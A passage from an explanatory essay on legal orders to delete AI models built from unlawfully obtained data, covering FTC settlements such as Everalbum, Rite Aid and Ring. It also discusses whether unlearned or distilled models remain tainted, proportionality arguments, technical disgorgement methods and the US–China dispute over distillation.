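| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Collecting Facebook data by deception | Any that "originated, in whole or in part, from" the data |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Misleading users of a photo app about face recognition and deletion | Any "developed in whole or in part using" the users' biometric information |
| WW International (formerly Weight Watchers), 2022 | Collecting children's data without proper parental consent | Almost the same wording as for Everalbum |
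| Ring, 2023 | Giving staff and contractors access to videos from customers' homes | Any developed from "review and annotation" of the videos, unless deletion is "technically infeasible" |
| Rite Aid, announced in 2023 | Using face recognition unfairly in its shops | Any "derived in whole or in part" from the customers' images |

The FTC used similar wording in 2024 and January 2025 against the software company Avast and the data brokers X-Mode, Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla.

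A deletion order can cover more than the unlawful data. Everalbum had to delete the face embeddings (lists of numbers that describe a face) of users who had not agreed to their creation. It also had to delete models built with biometric information from any user of the app. If a user consented before the deadline, Everalbum could keep that user's embedding but still had to delete the models.

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition software from outside vendors to look for suspected shoplifters. In one case, staff stopped a Black woman after the system matched her with an image described as "a white lady with blonde hair". The legal scholar Christina Lee (2025) points out in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* that the FTC objected to how Rite Aid used the system and did not allege that it had collected the images illegally. The deletion order still covered any model built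 from the images, which might not include the vendors' own software. Rite Aid also had to tell every company that had received the images to delete them, along with any models derived from them. Those companies had not agreed to the settlement, and it is unclear what would happen if they refused.

The FTC has not always ordered companies to delete their models. In 2023 it accused Amazon of illegally keeping children's voice recordings from its Alexa devices and using them to improve speech recognition. The order let Amazon keep its existing models but banned it from building or improving models with recordings it should have deleted.

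In 2014, the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, a face recognition company. OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai, and the site's privacy policy did not allow the transfer. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that OkCupid and its parent company settled with the FTC in March 2026 without paying a penalty. According to the FTC, the settlement permanently bans both from misrepresenting how they handle personal data. Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of wrongdoing, then confirmed that it had deleted the photos and the models trained on them, about twelve years after receiving the data. Nobody outside the company knows whether other firms have models derived from the deleted ones.

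### Whether the orders would reach B, C and D

Nearly all of these orders are settlements. The order against Cambridge Analytica was not, but the company had already shut down and did not contest it. No court had ruled on the remedy when Wilf-Townsend wrote, so nobody can be certain how far the orders' wording extends.

B and C are the easier cases because the developer made them by changing A's weights, and A originated in part from the thousand documents. "Originated" and "developed using" describe how somebody made a model, which unlearning cannot change. The developer might argue that after perfect unlearning no part of B comes from the documents any more, but this treats "in part" as a description of what the model contains.

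Whether an order covers D depends more on its exact wording. Under the Cambridge Analytica order, the text that B generated for D would probably count as information that originated in part from the documents, and D originated from that text. The Everalbum wording gives D's developer a better argument, because it covers models developed "using" the original data, and D's training used only B's outputs. A regulator could reply that building D required A and B, and that the developer used the documents to build A. The Ring order shows that the FTC is willing to follow indirect links, because it covers models developed from notes that people made while watching the videos, even if no model trained on the videos themselves.

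Training a new model from scratch on the other 999,000 documents is the safest alternative, though a strict regulator could still object to training settings the developer chose using the full million.

American criminal courts face a similar problem with evidence. They exclude what the police find in an illegal search and also what that search leads them to, which lawyers call the fruit of the poisonous tree. As Lee explains, prosecutors can still use such evidence if the police also got it from an independent source or would have discovered it anyway. The retraining standard resembles the second exception, since it compares a model with what the developer could have built without the data. But the legal exception is narrower, because it covers only what the police *would* have found, not everything they *could* have found. The FTC's wording has no such exception, so a developer would have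 to delete B even if it could prove that it would have built B without the documents.

### Deletion outside the FTC

In January 2025, South Korea's data protection authority ordered the Chinese payment company Alipay to destroy a model. According to Lee, the authority found that the payment services KakaoPay and Apple Pay had sent Alipay information about roughly 40 million KakaoPay users without proper consent. Alipay had used this information to build the model, which estimated how likely each user was to run out of funds. The authority also fined the two companies that sent the data.

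European authorities may also be able to order deletion under the European Data Protection Board's 2024 opinion. The opinion is more flexible than the FTC's wording because the authority has to decide whether deletion suits the case.

In American courts, Texas asked for the destruction of any neural network that Meta had trained or improved with unlawfully captured biometric data, but the 2024 settlement did not include this. The *New York Times* wants the court to order the destruction of all OpenAI models that "incorporate Times Works". It relies on a section of the US Copyright Act that lets courts order the destruction of items "by means of which" someone can reproduce unlawful copies. Under the plain words of the section, having trained on a news article is not enough if the model cannot reproduce any of it, so successful unlearning could matter much more here than in an FTC case. Courts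 "may" order destruction under the section, so they are also free to refuse.

### Gains, deterrence and what remains in the model

Supporters of deletion give three main reasons for it, and removing content from a model helps with only one of them.

Regulators most often argue that a company should not profit from breaking the law. World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement* quotes a statement by Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". He had objected in 2019 when the FTC fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube but let it keep the algorithm that the data had improved.

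Unlearning does little about such gains. If A earned money for two years before the complaint, the developer still has that money whatever B contains. B also lets the developer stay in business while a competitor that followed the law may still be training its first model. Perfect untraining would at least remove what the documents contributed to the model's performance, including the derived capabilities that Yoon and colleagues describe. But developers usually want to keep as much performance as they can, and most unlearning algorithms help them keep it.

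Deterrence is a separate reason to order deletion, because a penalty can discourage other companies even if the offender gained nothing. Wilf-Townsend quotes another commissioner, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, whose message to companies considering illegal data collection to train AI is "Not worth it." If the worst outcome were having to run an unlearning algorithm, collecting the data illegally would often be worth the risk. A large fine could deter just as well, but it is hard to set at the right level, and a company that has paid it can keep using the model.

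The remaining reason is that deleting a dataset does not delete what a model learned from it, and somebody may still be able to extract people's names and addresses from the model. The law professor Tiffany Li calls this remnant an "algorithmic shadow". Technical removal can address it if the content is gone rather than suppressed. But a model may also have learned to infer something private, such as a person's health or sexual orientation, from ordinary facts. It can then harm people who were never in the training data. Erasing individual records may not prevent this, and the developer would have to remove the model's ability to make such inferences.

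Preventing future harm matters more in law than the talk of ill-gotten gains suggests. In *AMG Capital Management* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a section of the FTC Act that the agency relies on in many court cases does not let it recover companies' past profits. Wilf-Townsend argues that model deletion is still allowed after this ruling because it takes no money and prevents future use. But if deletion is lawful because it prevents harm, a company with a thoroughly tested B can reply that there is no harm left to prevent. American courts are supposed to grant an injunction no broader than the harm requires, so this reply could succeed in a contested case even though the wording of the settlements does not allow for it.

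Margot Kaminski, who reviewed the articles by Wilf-Townsend and Lee for Jotwell, thinks both underrate the politics of deletion as a remedy. The FTC increasingly used deletion as it lost its power to recover money, and Kaminski suggests that the commissioners who promoted deletion may have been developing it as a substitute for that power.

### A small share of bad data in a large model

Wilf-Townsend's main objection is that the FTC's wording amounts to a "no bad bytes" rule, which requires deletion of a model if any of its data was unlawful, however little that data contributed. This mattered little in the early cases because Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum seem to have built specialised models that, unlike a large language model, owed much of their value to the unlawful data.

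Take Shakespeare's complete works, and suppose that training on them had been illegal. They contain 884,647 words, or about 1.18 million tokens. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, so Shakespeare's share would be

1,180,000 / 13,000,000,000,000 ≈ 0.000009 per cent.

Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $78 million, and the same share of that is about $7. This measure is crude, because some text contributes far more to a model than its length suggests. Without Shakespeare, GPT-4 would presumably be worse at discussing *Hamlet*, but it would still write software and translate documents. The FTC's wording would nevertheless require OpenAI to destroy the whole model. Wilf-Townsend adds that one unlawful 500-word blog post would have the same effect.

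Such a rule could discourage companies from building useful models. It would also give anyone with a small claim enormous bargaining power, since to avoid a trial, a company that might lose its main product would pay far more than the claim was worth. Private claimants have little reason to show restraint, though a public agency might.

Wilf-Townsend proposes that courts first estimate roughly how much the model is worth and how much of that value came from the unlawful data. If most of it did, deleting the model is usually fair. If not, the court should consider whether the developer knowingly broke the law, how deletion would affect each side and the public, and whether a milder remedy would work.

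The law already handles some property disputes this way. If a builder puts up an office block that, by an honest mistake, extends slightly onto a neighbour's land, courts have usually let the building stand and made the builder pay for the strip, provided that removing the intrusion would cost a great deal. Similarly, someone who mistakenly takes another person's timber and makes furniture from it may be able to keep the furniture and pay for the timber. Courts are much less lenient with people who knew that the land or timber belonged to somebody else.

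The thousand documents made up 0.1 per cent of A's data, about 11,000 times Shakespeare's share of GPT-4's data, but they probably account for little of A's commercial value. Under Wilf-Townsend's test, the outcome would then depend on whether the developer knew it was obtaining the documents unlawfully and on how much harm A could still do. A dangerous skill would count heavily in favour of deleting A, but much less in favour of deleting B if relearning tests showed that the skill was gone. The case could therefore depend on the evidence of removal, which is irrelevant under the FTC's wording.

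### Replies to the proportionality objection

Some supporters want deletion to be severe because fines have failed to change how large technology companies behave. A penalty larger than the gain can also be fair when regulators catch only some offenders. Suppose unlawful data adds $10 million to a model's value and regulators catch one company in four. If companies that are caught lose only the $10 million, the expected penalty is $2.5 million and breaking the law is still profitable. The penalty must be at least $40 million to cancel out the expected gain. Wilf-Townsend accepts this reasoning but says the penalty must still bear some relation to the harm. The reasoning could justify destroying a model worth four times what the data added to it, but not one worth a million times as much.

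Kaminski makes a practical objection in the Jotwell review. Regulators like deletion partly because it saves them from estimating the value of privacy or of the benefits of misconduct, and Wilf-Townsend's test would require those calculations. This is a real drawback, though a rough estimate would often be enough. A court does not need an exact figure to see that one novel contributes little to GPT-4. The calculation would be much harder for a general model that a company had fine-tuned on a small set of unlawful but very useful data. In that case, deleting only the fine-tuned version and going back to the original might remove the benefit without destroying everything else.

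The posts of a million bloggers may be worth a great deal to a model, even if any one blogger's posts are worth almost nothing. Wilf-Townsend suggests that courts hear small claims like theirs together, so that they can weigh the total harm against the value of the model.

Jeremy Straub argued in Lawfare in 2023 that deletion also harms the public by throwing away useful work, and proposed making the wrongfully obtained data public instead. That might suit traffic or weather data, but releasing children's health records or videos from people's bedrooms would repeat the original harm on a larger scale.

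Deletion may not be possible once a developer has published a model's weights. A court could order Meta to delete one of its Llama models, but the order would not normally bind the many other people and companies with copies. If A's weights were public, thousands of copies of A could remain in use even after the FTC made the developer delete A, B, C and D.

### How a model was made and what it does

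Lee argues that the name "algorithmic disgorgement" covers two remedies. The first responds to a wrong in creating a model, such as collecting the data illegally, and follows the principle that nobody should profit from wrongdoing. The second responds to harm from using a model, whatever its training data, and resembles a product recall, which can be justified even if the manufacturer did nothing wrong.

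Because of this distinction, B's good behaviour is relevant to some complaints and not to others. It does not answer a complaint that A's developer obtained documents unlawfully. If the complaint is that A gives dangerous advice, the deciding question is whether B does too, and lawful training would be no defence. Rite Aid's order mixes the two kinds of case, since the complaint was about use but the order covered whatever was derived from the data.

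A recall also allows milder measures. According to the Jotwell review, Lee observes that regulators dealing with faulty products can start with warning labels or minor repairs and go on to stop production or require refunds. Unlearning would be equivalent to a repair. The EU's AI Act already lets authorities order the recall or withdrawal of AI systems.

Lee is sceptical of both remedies because many companies may contribute to one AI system. One may collect the data, another train a general model, a third fine-tune it and a fourth sell the product. Deletion can miss the company at fault and ruin innocent ones. If a hospital had bought access to A to summarise patients' notes, deleting A would disrupt the hospital, even though it had nothing to do with the thousand documents.

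The counterargument is that companies could easily exploit an exception for innocent recipients. Alipay and Clarifai both got their data from other companies. If only the supplier had to delete anything, Clarifai could have kept using models built from the photos indefinitely. Lee's concern is stronger for a business that only uses a model than for one that built a model from the data, even if neither has broken the law.

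### Remedies short of deletion

A court that wanted to remove only the unlawful contribution would need to know what each technical method can guarantee. Achille and colleagues, who all had positions at Amazon Web Services, use "disgorgement" as a technical term for reducing or eliminating the effects of improperly used data on a model. They classify the methods by when the developer has to act and how strong a guarantee each method gives. The last column of the table adds how each method would fare under a strict history test.

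| Method | When the developer acts | Guarantee | Does the result still descend from the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the data | After the complaint | Certain | No |
| Unlearning | After the complaint | Statistical | Yes |
| Separate models for separate parts of the data | Before training | Certain | No, once the affected models are gone |
| Differential privacy | During training | Statistical | Yes |
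| Dataset emulation | Before training | Certain, for features the developer rules out | Yes, through the synthetic data |

Training a separate model on each source is useful when a developer may have to remove all the material from one source at once. Suppose a developer has a five-year licence for a photographic archive. It can train one model on the archive alone, combine that model's answers with those of other models, and stop using that model when the licence runs out. This requires no retraining, but the archive has to be varied enough to produce a useful model by itself.

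In dataset emulation, the developer makes a synthetic dataset that follows the general patterns of the original but stays as far as possible from each of its items, then trains the final model on the synthetic data alone. Achille and colleagues compare this to a clean room, because the final model's training data excludes the originals and people can inspect all of it. In their test with pictures of flowers, a model trained on the synthetic pictures identified 52 per cent of flowers correctly, compared with 96 per cent for one trained on the originals, so they did not consider the method ready for use.

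D resembles the product of such a clean room, especially if somebody checks B's text before D trains on it. But inspection would not reliably catch subliminal traits or facts that B's probabilities reveal. It also would not satisfy an order that covers everything originating "in part" from the documents, because the synthetic data comes from them too.

Courts could also order the developer to add output filters or to pay a fee each time the model produced something close to a protected work. Wilf-Townsend thinks a fee might give the developer a good reason to improve its filters without making a judge choose the technology. The judge would still have to decide how similar to a protected work an output must be to trigger the fee. In the podcast episode *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Lee, 2026), Lee discusses training-data attribution, which estimates how much particular examples influenced a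 model. If attribution became reliable for large models, it could help courts compare the value of the unlawful data with that of the whole model.

### Descent through outputs

Private licences can define which models count as derivatives, which the FTC's wording leaves uncertain. If A had a licence like Stable Diffusion's, which covers models distilled to perform similarly, D would be a derivative even though it has none of A's weights and may contain nothing objectionable.

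The condition about similar performance is important because AI-generated text is now common on the web, and a developer who collects a billion pages will probably pick up some of B's writing by accident. The licence would not make the resulting model a derivative of B, because nobody trained it to perform like B. The Cambridge Analytica wording, "in whole or in part", has no such limit. Read strictly, it could connect the new model with the thousand documents, through B and A, if just one of B's essays were among those pages. The European Commission's one-third threshold for modified models avoids this problem because it is based on computing power, but it determines only who has a provider's duties, not whether a taint has passed on.

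Governments and model owners now make accusations about a model's descent. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Anthropic had made a similar accusation against three Chinese laboratories earlier that year. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict its use to build competing models.

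*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The sides could agree on who trained on whose outputs and still disagree about whether the practice is wrong and how much it helped.

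The main complaint in this dispute is that the developers of the Chinese models gained an advantage from work that American companies had paid for. That complaint doesn't depend on the models containing anything harmful, and unlearning a few facts or filtering some outputs would not resolve it. A fingerprint might help prove that a student model learned from a particular teacher, but it could not show whether the developer had permission or how much of the student's ability came from that teacher.

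The argument could also be used against the American companies. If training on another company's outputs without permission taints a model, newspapers and authors can ask why training on their articles and books without permission does not. OpenAI could reply that its terms of service are a contract, whereas copyright law has exceptions that may allow the training. That legal distinction is reasonable, but it depends on which rule the developer broke, which can't be determined from the model's descent alone. Deletion would also be hard to enforce, because people around the world have downloaded the weights that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba published.
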